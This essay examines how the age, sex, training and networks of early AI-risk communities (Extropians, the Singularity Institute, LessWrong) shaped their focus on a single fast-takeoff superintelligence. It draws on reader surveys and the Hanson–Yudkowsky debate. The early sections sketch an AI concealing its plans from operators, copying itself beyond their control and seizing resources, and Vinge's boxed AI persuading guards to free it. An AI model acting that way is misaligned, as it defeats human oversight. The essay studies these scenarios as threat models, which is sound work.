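# How the demographics of early AI risk communities shaped which threat models prevailed

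## What is being explained, and what would count as evidence

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. Writers raised versions of the idea in the nineteenth century, but people began to organise around it only in the last years of the twentieth, at first on mailing lists and blogs and later through small institutes and charities. Most members of these early groups were young men with a background in computing or philosophy who lived in, or wrote for, a few English-speaking centres such as the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford.

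They also came to share a threat model, which is an account of what causes a harm, by which steps, and what fails to stop it. In theirs, a single AI system improves itself quickly, escapes its makers' control and overpowers everyone else. They gave much less attention to slow failures of institutions, markets and states. This emphasis lasted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reported that two scenarios had motivated most work on existential risk from AI: deliberate misuse by people, and an abrupt bid for power by a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted.

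The question is how far the make-up of early AI risk communities explains which danger they put first. A risk community here means people who share a concern about a danger and work on it through common forums, organisations and funders. "Demographics" covers age, gender, region and education, including field of study. These traits occurred together in the early communities, so studying any one community cannot show which trait mattered. Comparing communities with different combinations of these traits is more likely to show this.

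### Two families of threat model

Suppose a company builds a system that does AI research about as well as the company's own staff, and gives it a mundane goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, an example the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular. The system improves its own design, and each improved version finds the next improvement sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. Within weeks the system can out-plan any human organisation. Its operators would switch it off if they knew what it was going to do, so it hides its plans until copies of it are running on machines they do not control. Then it takes the energy, factories and raw materials it needs. No other AI is close enough in ability to stop it, and governments have had almost no time to respond.

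That is the lone superintelligence scenario, and its pace, from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in days to months, is called a fast takeoff. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) identifies two claims that such stories usually rest on. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a more intelligent system need not be kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, so a system can be dangerous even if its final goal is harmless. In another of Kasirzadeh's examples, which a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis appropriates the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Neither thesis implies that the takeover is fast or that only one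 system is involved. Those features come from a further assumption about the speed of self-improvement.

In another scenario, a decade passes and no system does anything of the kind. A shipping firm lets AI choose its suppliers and set its prices, and it undercuts rivals that still pay people to do this. The rivals adopt AI too or go out of business. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to do. As wages shrink, households have less to spend, and a growing share of what firms produce goes to other firms' machines. The state now depends on taxes on AI profits and has less reason to care what its citizens want. Ministries let AI draft the rules because other countries' ministries do. In the tenth year, parliament votes to reverse course, but finds that none of the remaining employees know how to run the ports and that the country cannot afford to stop the AI systems that run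 them.

In a systemic threat model like this one, the harm comes from competition, institutions or many interacting systems, and no single AI is responsible. It usually goes with a slow takeoff, in which AI passes from human-level to superhuman over years, with large visible effects on the economy along the way. Kulveit and colleagues describe the mechanism in the story. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they cannot function without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI can do the work, institutions lose that dependence on people and much of the pressure to look after them, without anyone having to plot it.

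Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. In accumulative risk, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs weaken a society's resilience until a modest shock causes irreversible collapse. But whether a catastrophe arrives as one event or as a build-up is a separate matter from how many actors cause it. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) illustrates the difference. Christiano thought the stock image, in which one powerful AI quickly gains a decisive advantage, was probably wrong. Half of his alternative is a slow decline as machine learning gets better at pursuing whatever people can measure. In the other half, influence-seeking patterns spread gradually through trained systems and end in sudden breakdown. So for any community, it is worth asking separately whether its members feared one AI or many actors, and whether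 they expected the danger to take days or years.

The systemic family also has omissions, so it can't serve as a neutral baseline for judging the other. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both depict a society that slides into catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse. Political movements, open conflict and changes in public mood barely appear, though any of them could slow or redirect the process. Anyone who attributes the early groups' omissions to a narrow background must also explain the omissions of these later and more varied authors.

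### How background could shape a threat model

People's backgrounds can influence which theory they accept only where the evidence leaves room for it. The philosopher of science Helen Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that data never settle a theory on their own. A set of correlations becomes evidence for a cause only with the help of background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses for people who assume different things. Appealing to simplicity doesn't settle the choice either, because scientists value different things in a theory. Many prefer the one with fewer kinds of entity, while the feminist scientists Longino discusses often value variety of entities and mutual interaction between them. Longino was not writing about AI, but threat models seem to present a similar choice, since one agent with one goal is much simpler than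 many interacting firms, ministries and voters.

AI risk leaves more room than most subjects for a community's demographics to shape its conclusions. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) points out that researchers cannot test an AI until it fails if the failure might destroy civilisation, so the field works from sparse and indirect evidence. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. This is limited evidence, because the sample was small and had a single coder (the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to about 28%). The sample also consists of technical work on real systems, and when the early essays on superintelligence were written, there were no such systems to examine.

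There are four ways demographics might have shaped which threat models prevailed. The simplest is selection, the effect of who joins and who stays. After reading an essay about a self-improving program, someone who has spent years programming may find the idea easy to take seriously, while someone who studies labour markets may lose interest and never come back.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed a more ambitious theory in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Nobody can attend to every danger, so they asked how people decide which ones to guard against. *Pollution as Moral Coercion* (Wildavsky, 1982) answers that people single out the dangers whose avoidance protects a way of life they prefer. That would explain why Americans who worried about foreign attack tended not to worry about pollution. A review in The New York Review of Books (1982) retells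 an example from *Risk and Culture* of a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, yet singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern. The theory also holds that voluntary groups fall apart easily and that a shared threat holds them together. For this purpose, the book observes, "the idea of global, irreversible damage serves well".

The theory clearly fits groups devoted to existential risk, but only partly. Slow disempowerment would be just as global and irreversible, so the theory might explain why a voluntary group settles on the end of the world without explaining why it blames one machine. It also concerns how people organise, not their age or sex, and the reviewer thought its evidence was just inviting anecdotes and an ill-tested map. Its most useful claim is that group and danger create each other, because this allows causation to run the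 other way. A threat model about self-improving software may attract young programmers, in which case the demographics are a result of the threat model. An explanation based on selection must also account for the so-called white male effect, the frequent survey finding that white men rate hazards lower than other people do.

Socialisation is the effect that membership itself has on a person's views after they join a community. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied how scientific settings change the scientists who work in them. One of her historical examples, in *What Is a Laboratory* (1999), is the move from bedside to clinical medicine in Paris around 1800. The bedside doctor visited the patient's home, listened for days, avoided jargon and took care not to frown. In the new clinics, doctors worked in groups, reached their judgements in Latin and learned to hear and classify noises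 through a stethoscope. Skill in conversation no longer brought a doctor standing. A newcomer to a forum where people gain high standing by reasoning well about hypothetical agents is in a comparable position, whatever he thought before joining.

The same episode shows how an idea can depend on a discipline's tools. Bedside doctors identified an illness by its symptoms, whereas clinicians took it to be a lesion in the body, which a doctor could observe directly only by dissecting a corpse. Knorr Cetina uses the term "epistemic culture" for a community together with its ways of making and vouching for knowledge. In *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, Kruse and Silvast give the strong version of the claim, which is that different machinery would have constructed different knowledge. Decision theory and computer science offer a ready-made concept, the agent that maximises a goal, and writers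 with that training will tend to think of dangers as agents. Jedlička similarly complains that the gradual scenarios lean on systems theory and make little use of the sociology of conflict. The idea of an epistemic culture extends to people with blogs and thought experiments only by analogy, because Knorr Cetina's main fieldwork was in molecular biology and particle physics, where the machinery is literal.

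Networks and money can change which view prevails without changing anyone's mind, because they determine whose essays reach readers and who can afford to work on the subject full time. Longino lists four conditions that a community must meet before its consensus counts as knowledge: public forums for criticism, real changes of view in response to it, shared standards, and equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement does not rest on economic power or on shutting dissenters out. Critics of the AI alignment community think it fails the last condition. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report complaints that the community was better organised than its critics, better at recruiting students and better at placing sympathisers in influential posts. They add that some in the community dispute that there is any imbalance of resources. They also warn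 against sorting everyone into two camps, which is a risk in any comparison of communities.

### Rival explanations

Perhaps the arguments prevailed because they were good. The two theses behind the paperclip story are short and general, and a reader of any background can follow them. If they persuaded mostly young programmers at first, that may be because mostly young programmers were reading them.

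The communities may instead have inherited older ideas. Kasirzadeh traces the worry about machines taking control to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, Alan Turing in 1950, the cybernetics founder Norbert Wiener in 1960 and the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966. None of them belonged to these communities. But all four were men writing in English and three were mathematicians, so this history moves the demographic explanation to an earlier period more than it refutes it.

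A handful of founders may have set the agenda. Kasirzadeh credits the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with starting the discussion after 2000, and Bostrom with giving it a systematic form. If either had taken up a different danger, people much like their readers might now be worrying about that one. Donors may also have shaped the agenda by funding anyone who would work on a danger they already believed in. This differs from the network route, in which people receive money because of their social connections.

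Finally, people may have based their idea of the threat on the technology of the day. Kasirzadeh notes in passing that discussions of decisive risk developed around reinforcement learning, in which a single agent acts on an environment to collect reward. A chatbot used by millions of firms brings different threats to mind. Christiano's essay fits this explanation poorly, since it appeared more than three years before ChatGPT.

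The table sets out what each explanation leads one to expect.

| Explanation | If it is right, the cases should show | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People leaned towards the view before they joined, and doubters left | Recruits arrived with the same views as outsiders |
| Socialisation | Views move towards the group's after joining, whatever the newcomer's background | Veterans believe what they believed on arrival |
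| Tools of a discipline | Threat models follow training, even among people in the same group | People with the same training divide freely |
| Networks and money | Rival scenarios existed early but lacked forums, posts and grants | Rivals had equal backing and still lost |
| Good arguments | People of varied backgrounds converge once they study the case | Agreement stops at the edge of the community, however long outsiders study |
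| Older ideas | The scenario was nearly complete before the community formed | Its crucial steps first appear inside the community |
| Founders | Similar people with other founders fear other things | Several groups reach the same scenario independently |
| Donors | Emphasis shifts after the grants do | The scenario prevailed before any large donor arrived |
| Technology of the day | All groups change their threat models when the dominant kind of AI changes | Groups facing the same technology keep different threat models |

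Several of these explanations can be true at once. Outsiders who come to share a view may have been persuaded by a good argument, or influenced by two years among people who already held it. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish selection from socialisation, because either would leave members agreeing with one another. It is more useful to know which views people held before joining, and whether the money came before or after the belief. Cases where people of similar background feared different things, or people of different background feared the same thing, are also useful.

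### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Judging a belief true or false by its origin alone is the genetic fallacy. A fire inspector who owns shares in a sprinkler company has a motive for finding fault with the wiring, but the wiring may still be faulty, and the way to find out is to look at it. Even if every demographic route proved strong, the lone superintelligence scenario could still be correct, and a more varied set of authors would not make a systemic threat model true. Bristow and colleagues make the related point that a research community can have objectionable origins and still develop in valuable directions.

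Douglas and Wildavsky ran into this difficulty early. Wildavsky himself asked whether facts still have a place if values dominate the choice of risks, and answered that facts do not come with their own interpretation. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that some pollution does make people ill. A 1978 British government report had estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that an accident at a gas plant on the Thames would kill more than 1,500 people, and the reviewer doubted that anyone needed sociology to explain why people feared such an accident.

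How people came to hold a view affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Many people outside the field rely on the fact that thoughtful people inside it are worried. If a hundred people joined a group because they already held a view, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a hundred people who reached it separately.

A community's narrow origin can also point to questions that nobody has asked. The philosopher Sandra Harding argues that ordinary scientific method catches the biases of individuals but misses those a whole community shares, because no colleague is placed to object. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she defends the view that a person's social situation both enables and limits what they can know. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, in which men who leave cooking, cleaning and nursing to women tend to see that arrangement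 as natural, and so do not ask why one group does the work or what the economy would look like otherwise. Anyone can ask these questions if they start from the lives of the people who do the work.

Harding added that such a starting point guarantees nothing about the answer. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, the philosopher Alison Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever believed that marginalised people automatically know better, though critics often attribute this view to them. For the early AI risk groups, the more modest version of standpoint theory suggests looking for alternatives that members never argued against because no member had thought to raise them.

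## Extropians, the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, 1988 to 2016

Most parts of the lone superintelligence scenario predate any community organised around the danger. They came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993. All three were men with long careers behind them. Wiener was 65 when he wrote, and Good and Vinge were both 48.

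In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener worried about a machine that pursues exactly the aim its owners gave it. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had already learned to beat him, so a machine could go beyond what its designer understood. It could also act so fast that people would notice a mistake only afterwards. Wiener imagined officers training a machine on war games. If the scoring rules differ from what the officers want for their country, the machine may choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

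Good contributed the idea of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than they could. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

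Vinge told a NASA symposium that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this the technological singularity, because nobody could predict events beyond it. He also argued that locking the machine up would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its guards would have what felt to it like years to work out helpful-sounding advice that would get it released.

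By 1993, the wrong goal, the self-improvement, the speed and the escape had therefore all appeared in print, which supports explaining the scenario by older ideas. But Wiener, Vinge and Good also described dangers that involve no rogue machine. Wiener wrote to the head of the American car workers' union in 1949 to warn of factories without employees, and in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he feared that a few people would use machines to control everyone else. Vinge thought that no law could stop the singularity, because any country or firm that held back would lose to one that did not. Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and blamed international competition.

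The ideas these groups inherited thus included the beginnings of both kinds of threat model, but the groups developed one much further than the other. Something other than the inherited ideas must explain why.

### The Extropians

In 1988 Max More, a 24-year-old philosophy student who had moved from Oxford to Los Angeles, started a magazine called *Extropy* with a fellow student, Tom Bell. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy. An email list and an Extropy Institute followed in the early 1990s. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. They discussed freezing the dead for later revival (cryonics), copying minds into computers, private digital money, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler's ideas about molecular nanotechnology. Programmers, cryptographers, engineers and graduate students were prominent among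 them. The movement was centred in California, but anyone with an email address could take part through the list.

Their politics were strongly libertarian. More's statement of Extropian principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that markets and other decentralised systems arrange human affairs better than planners do. This might help explain why systemic threat models did not catch on. Someone who trusts markets to correct themselves is unlikely to look for existential risks in ordinary competition, and will more readily fear a single agent powerful enough to ignore the market.

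Most Extropians, though, hoped for superintelligence rather than fearing it, and "dynamic optimism" was another of More's principles. Yet they were much like the people who later organised against AI risk, and in several cases they were the same people. They had also read the same work by Vinge. Being a young man with a technical education and libertarian opinions therefore did not lead directly to fear of superintelligence. At most, that background made superintelligence seem real and important, without determining whether people welcomed it.

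No good census of the early Extropians exists, but later surveys of transhumanists give some idea of who was drawn to these subjects. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make transhumanism more academic and less libertarian. (Bostrom had also been on the Extropian list, and his later work at Oxford brought the worry about superintelligence to a much larger public.) When the association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of respondents were men. A 2012 survey of transhumanists by the Terasem movement drew 818 responses, 90.1% from men and 55.2% from people under 30. Moving away from libertarian politics evidently did little to change the sex ratio.

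### One person, two views

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, joined the Extropian list as a teenager. He had left school early and taught himself mathematics and programming. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he wrote at about 17, he argued that humanity's task was to produce something smarter than itself as soon as possible and leave the remaining problems to it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it with money from an internet business. Its purpose was to speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

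The same year he started a mailing list called SL4. The name came from a scale he had devised for how much technological change a person could contemplate without shock, which ran from ordinary modern life at level zero to the singularity and minds far beyond the human at level four. The list was for people comfortable at level four, so its members were clearly self-selected. Anyone who thought superintelligence absurd, or unemployment a more serious subject, had little reason to subscribe.

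Over the next three years Yudkowsky reversed his position. In autobiographical posts in 2008, he explained that he had believed in an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey, so a superintelligence would be moral without anyone having to make it good. In 2000 he began working on how to build moral goals into an AI, at first only as a precaution. The more he worked on it, the less reason he saw for intelligence to make an AI good. By about 2003 he thought of a superintelligence as a very powerful process for reaching whatever goal it had, and he concluded that he might have destroyed the world if somebody had given him the means to carry out his earlier plan. The institute changed its purpose accordingly and moved to Silicon Valley in 2005.

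His sex, schooling, first language and circle of correspondents did not change, so they cannot explain the reversal. He did grow older, and becoming responsible for an institute may have made him more cautious. He also wrote his account years later and had an interest in showing that he had reasoned his way out of an error. Still, anyone can examine the argument he describes, which amounts to accepting the orthogonality thesis. Good's change of mind also suggests a cause other than demographics, since a statistician in his eighties had little in common with a self-taught programmer of 23 except the subject.

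Both before and after the reversal, Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself quickly until nobody else could compete with it. He thought the outcome would depend on that first system's design, and that governments, firms and voters would hardly matter. The argument about morality changed his forecast from paradise to extinction, but it didn't change the scenario leading there. If demographics had an influence here, it was more likely on the scenario, because he shared that with the people around him. Correspondents who had spent their careers in trade unions or ministries would probably have asked what governments and firms were doing in the meantime.

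### Who read LessWrong

Yudkowsky came to think that people would not reason well about AI until they reasoned better in general. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, several hundred essays on belief, evidence and cognitive bias. They appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson rejected his account of a fast takeoff, and the two debated it in 2008. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new community site, LessWrong. For the first weeks its rules barred discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence, to keep those topics from dominating the site.

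Scott Alexander, one of the site's best-known writers, surveyed its readers in 2009 and every year from 2011 to 2014. In the first survey, 160 of 166 respondents were men. The 2011 survey had 1,090 responses, 972 from men and 92 from women. The median age was 25, and 90% of respondents were under 38. Students made up 43%, and about a third of all respondents worked in or studied computing. Only 3.9% were in AI, 3.6% in philosophy and 5.8% in the social sciences. In 2012, three quarters of respondents lived in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia.

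Later surveys show what changed and what did not.

| Year | Responses | Male | Mean age | Students | Other computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 89% | 27.2 | 43% | about a third | 3.9% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 89% | 27.8 | 41% | 35% | 3.3% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 87% | 27.7 | 37% | 39% | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 186 | 89% | 30.1 | 20% | 41% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 558 | 89% | 30.5 | 26% | 41% | 15.6% |
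| 2024 | 279 | 92% | 32.0 | 19% | 42% | 15.4% |

The largest survey, in 2016, had 3,083 responses. About 85% of those who stated their sex were men, and the mean age was 28. The most recent results are for 2024. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) was open until January 2026, but LessWrong's index of surveys, *Surveys*, lists no results from it. The figures for men are based on sex, and in the last two surveys on sex at birth, so they include trans women. Counted by gender, 81% of respondents in 2024 were men.

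Over fifteen years, the readership became a few years older and people with jobs replaced many of the students, while the sex ratio hardly changed after 2011. Few of the early readers were AI specialists. The people reading about the dangers of AI in 2011 knew computers well as programmers, but few of them could have known from their own work how AI research was done, or how slowly it was then progressing.

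Respondents chose to take part in these surveys, which limits what the figures can show. In 2012 Alexander found that friends at the centre of the community had never heard of the survey. Some 1,390 accounts had written at least ten comments on the site by then, yet only about 600 respondents had ever commented. Samples also change from year to year for reasons unrelated to the community. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that respondents had fewer academic credentials than before, but leaves open whether readers had changed or different readers had answered. In 2023 the organiser, who writes as Screwtape, saw a larger one-day jump in responses after two podcasts mentioned the survey than after LessWrong put a banner on its front page.

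The small surveys of recent years probably over-represent the most committed members. In 2014, 28% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. *2022 Survey Results* reports 40%, from a sample an eighth of the size. So the rise in AI workers from 3% to 18% may be partly due to a change in who replied.

The figure for the proportion of men is much more reliable. Men would have had to answer the 2011 survey at more than ten times the rate of women for half the readership to have been female. Three separate groups also found that about 90% were men, although their members overlapped and all three relied on volunteers.

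A more serious gap is that none of these surveys reached people who had left, or who had read one essay and never returned. If selection shaped the community's views, doubters would have been more likely to leave, and the surveys would have missed those who did.

### What the readers feared

Alexander asked LessWrong's members which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In three surveys, the most common answer was a bioengineered pandemic, although one might have expected AI given who the members were and whose site they were reading.

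| Likeliest catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 20.6% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 15.8% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

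The 2011 gap of 14 votes, 194 to 180, could easily be chance. The gaps of 112 votes in 2012 and 66 in 2014 are too large for that. In 2012 AI came third, behind environmental collapse. In 2011 economic or political collapse, the option nearest to a systemic failure, drew only about a quarter fewer votes than AI.

Readers noticed this at the time. One pointed out that 38.5% of respondents in 2011 had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, and asked whether the Singularity Institute had explained itself badly or the crowd was wiser than the institute. Another had expected the opposite result, since worry about AI was part of why the site existed. A third said that if 83.5% had chosen AI, critics would have taken it as proof of groupthink.

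The wording of the question explains some of the result. It has a deadline of 2100, and the median respondent in 2011 expected the singularity in 2080. At least a quarter of those who gave a date chose 2150 or later, so they had little reason to pick AI, however dangerous they thought it was. The threshold of 90% dead also differs from existential risk. Survivors of an engineered plague that killed 90% of people could rebuild, whereas in the standard story a hostile superintelligence kills everyone. Respondents could therefore consistently choose the plague as more likely while thinking that a hostile superintelligence would be worse.

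Another weakness was that the list of answers offered only one AI catastrophe, "unfriendly AI", which was the Singularity Institute's own term. Someone who feared that competing firms would slowly hand over the economy to machines had to tick the same box as someone who feared a single machine, or choose economic collapse, which left out AI. The surveys therefore measure how many readers feared AI most, but not which AI threat model those readers held. It seems that nobody drafting the questionnaire thought the distinction worth including, which is some evidence of how completely the single-machine scenario defined the subject.

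Answers to other questions did vary with demographics. In 2011 men gave an average probability of 24.7% that someone now living would reach the age of 1,000, and women gave 9.2%. The sample included only 92 women, so the gap could have been due to chance, but in 2012 the averages were similar, at 24.3% and 10.5%. Men and women gave nearly the same average probability that God exists in 2012, 5.9% and 6.2%, so the women were not simply more sceptical about everything. Men and women differed on cryonics and the other claims that Alexander grouped as science fiction. Older respondents in 2011 were also less inclined to believe transhumanist claims.

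Because nine in ten respondents in the 2011 sample were men, the overall average of 23.6% was very near the men's own. If half the respondents had been women and each sex had kept its average, the overall figure would have been noticeably but not drastically lower, at about 17%. This assumes that the missing women would have thought like the few who responded. Women who had stayed on a site full of such claims were probably more receptive to them than most women, so the true effect is likely larger.

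This may also ease the difficulty posed by the white male effect, white men's tendency to rate hazards low. People will fear a superintelligence only if they believe somebody could build it. Men may be slower to see danger in familiar technology, but they may also be quicker to believe that an extraordinary technology is possible. That readiness to believe could matter more when the technology does not yet exist.

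The published results don't compare men's and women's views on AI itself, but they do compare views by age. In *2014 Survey Results*, Alexander reported that younger respondents agreed more with the mission of the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The correlation of −0.15 among 1,404 people was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in their answers. Half the respondents were between 22 and 31, and a narrow age range tends to weaken a correlation, so the difference between young and old in the wider population could be greater.

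Other beliefs predicted agreement with MIRI better than age did. Agreement correlated at 0.29 with the belief that someone then alive would reach 1,000, and at 0.26 with belief in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky defends at length in the Sequences but which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Alexander suspected that a general factor of agreement with the Sequences explained the whole cluster of beliefs. Readers may have absorbed these beliefs from the essays, which would be socialisation, or the people who kept reading may have been those who already liked such ideas.

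Comparing veterans with newcomers partly tests whether socialisation shaped members' beliefs. In 2011 and 2012 veterans were more likely to believe in many worlds and less likely to believe in God, which is consistent with the essays having persuaded them. However, people who disagreed may simply have left before they became veterans. Veterans were also less likely to believe that cryonics would work in 2011, and in 2012 length of membership made no difference to that belief. Alexander did not report the same comparison for AI.

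In the 2014 survey, respondents who thought a global catastrophe more likely appear to have supported MIRI more, as one would expect given that MIRI was devoted to preventing one. The result puzzled him because he read the answers as the probability of catastrophe, which reversed the correlation. Respondents were almost certainly giving the probability of survival. Earlier surveys had asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 *without* such a catastrophe, and the average answer in 2014, 72%, is close to the 71% of 2012.

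### Readers, writers and donors

If most readers in 2011 thought something other than AI was more likely to kill them, AI's prominence in the community cannot have reflected majority opinion. Most of them had come through an interest in reasoning or through a story, and found an argument about AI after they arrived. In 2011, 18% of survey respondents said they had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long piece of fan fiction about a Harry who applies scientific method to magic. By 2014 it was 26%. Others followed links from blogs, including one on atheism, or came from Overcoming Bias.

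In 2014 only 6.8% of survey respondents had ever posted an article in the main section of the site, while 35% read it without an account. Donations were even more concentrated. Just over a thousand people answered the 2014 question about gifts to MIRI and its sister charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. Their gifts averaged $512 per respondent, or about half a million dollars in a year, but at least three quarters of them had given nothing. The donors' preferences would have counted for a great deal, but an unweighted survey of readers gives them little weight.

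The people who founded, wrote for and funded the community, above all Yudkowsky, therefore better explain AI's place in it. The contrast with the Extropians supports this. More and Yudkowsky addressed very similar audiences, and each audience gathered around its founder's attitude to superintelligence. But two cases with overlapping members are weak evidence for a general rule that founders set the agenda.

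Readers generally supported their founder's focus on AI risk. In 2014 the average survey respondent rated agreement with MIRI's mission at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its effectiveness at 3.2. Many people must have supported work on AI risk without thinking AI the likeliest catastrophe. That could have been reasonable, since a danger that almost nobody works on may deserve attention ahead of a likelier one that already has ministries and laboratories devoted to it. In 2011 public health agencies and biosecurity specialists were working on engineered pandemics, while the Singularity Institute was one of very few organisations working on superintelligence. Its founders chose the subject, but the audience had to find the choice reasonable. The readers' backgrounds could have mattered here, because programmers needed little persuading that software might one day rewrite itself.

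Political outlook seems to have mattered less than the Extropian episode might suggest. Libertarians were about 45% of respondents in 2009, 32% in 2011 and 25% in 2014, when a clear majority called themselves liberals or social democrats. If faith in markets had directed attention towards AI and away from failing institutions, respondents' choice of catastrophe should have shifted as the share of libertarians fell. Instead, the share naming AI was almost the same in 2014 as in 2011, and the share naming economic or political collapse fell slightly. The comparison is rough because the political labels respondents could choose from changed over these years. It also covers readers rather than writers, who may have kept the older politics for longer.

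The professional make-up of LessWrong's readership changed after the threat model was in place. In 2014, five years after LessWrong opened and fourteen after the Singularity Institute was founded, fewer than 3% of survey respondents worked in or studied AI. By 2022 the figure was 18%, and in 2024 almost a quarter of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community. The AI industry had also grown much larger by then, and the later samples were small and committed. But some of these people had presumably entered the field because of what they read on the site. To that extent the belief shaped the demographics, and using a 2024 survey to explain where the belief came from would be misleading.

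## An economist and a self-taught AI theorist: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The best-known early challenge to the lone superintelligence scenario came from inside the community. In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the scenario in dozens of posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2011 they debated it again at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), an ebook of more than 700 pages, collects both rounds. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden rise in ability.

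The two men make a rough natural comparison because both were American, both had been Extropians, and they had read much of the same material. Hanson, born in 1959, taught economics at George Mason University, while Yudkowsky was twenty years younger and self-taught. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

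The contrast between economist and AI theorist is less sharp than the job titles suggest, because Hanson also knew computing. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky began by treating intelligence as a form of optimisation, the ability to hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. If someone shuffled the atoms of a car at random, they would almost never form anything that could carry a passenger. A process that reliably produces cars must therefore be doing a great deal of searching. Natural selection and human engineers both do this kind of work, but engineers do it far faster. (Bostrom later put optimisation power into an equation for the speed of takeoff.)

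Nearly all optimisation so far has left the optimiser unchanged. Natural selection produced cats without cats changing how natural selection works, and scientists keep improving their theories and instruments with brains much like those of the first farmers. Recursive self-improvement would change that. Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest receives a steady income, *y = mt* in total after time *t*, while someone who reinvests it gets exponential growth, *dy/dt = my*. An AI's growth might be faster still. In one sketch he used *dy/dt = e^y*, whose solution, *y = −ln(C − t)*, becomes infinite at time *C*. He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought it would be very odd if growth followed the same curve as before once the improving computers were doing the research.

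Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain why the change might be sudden. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. With 57 layers in place and the control rod far enough out, *k* reached 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have levelled off. By Yudkowsky's analogy, an AI whose improvements each lead to slightly fewer than one further improvement will stall, and one just above that threshold will take off. For growth to stay moderate, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

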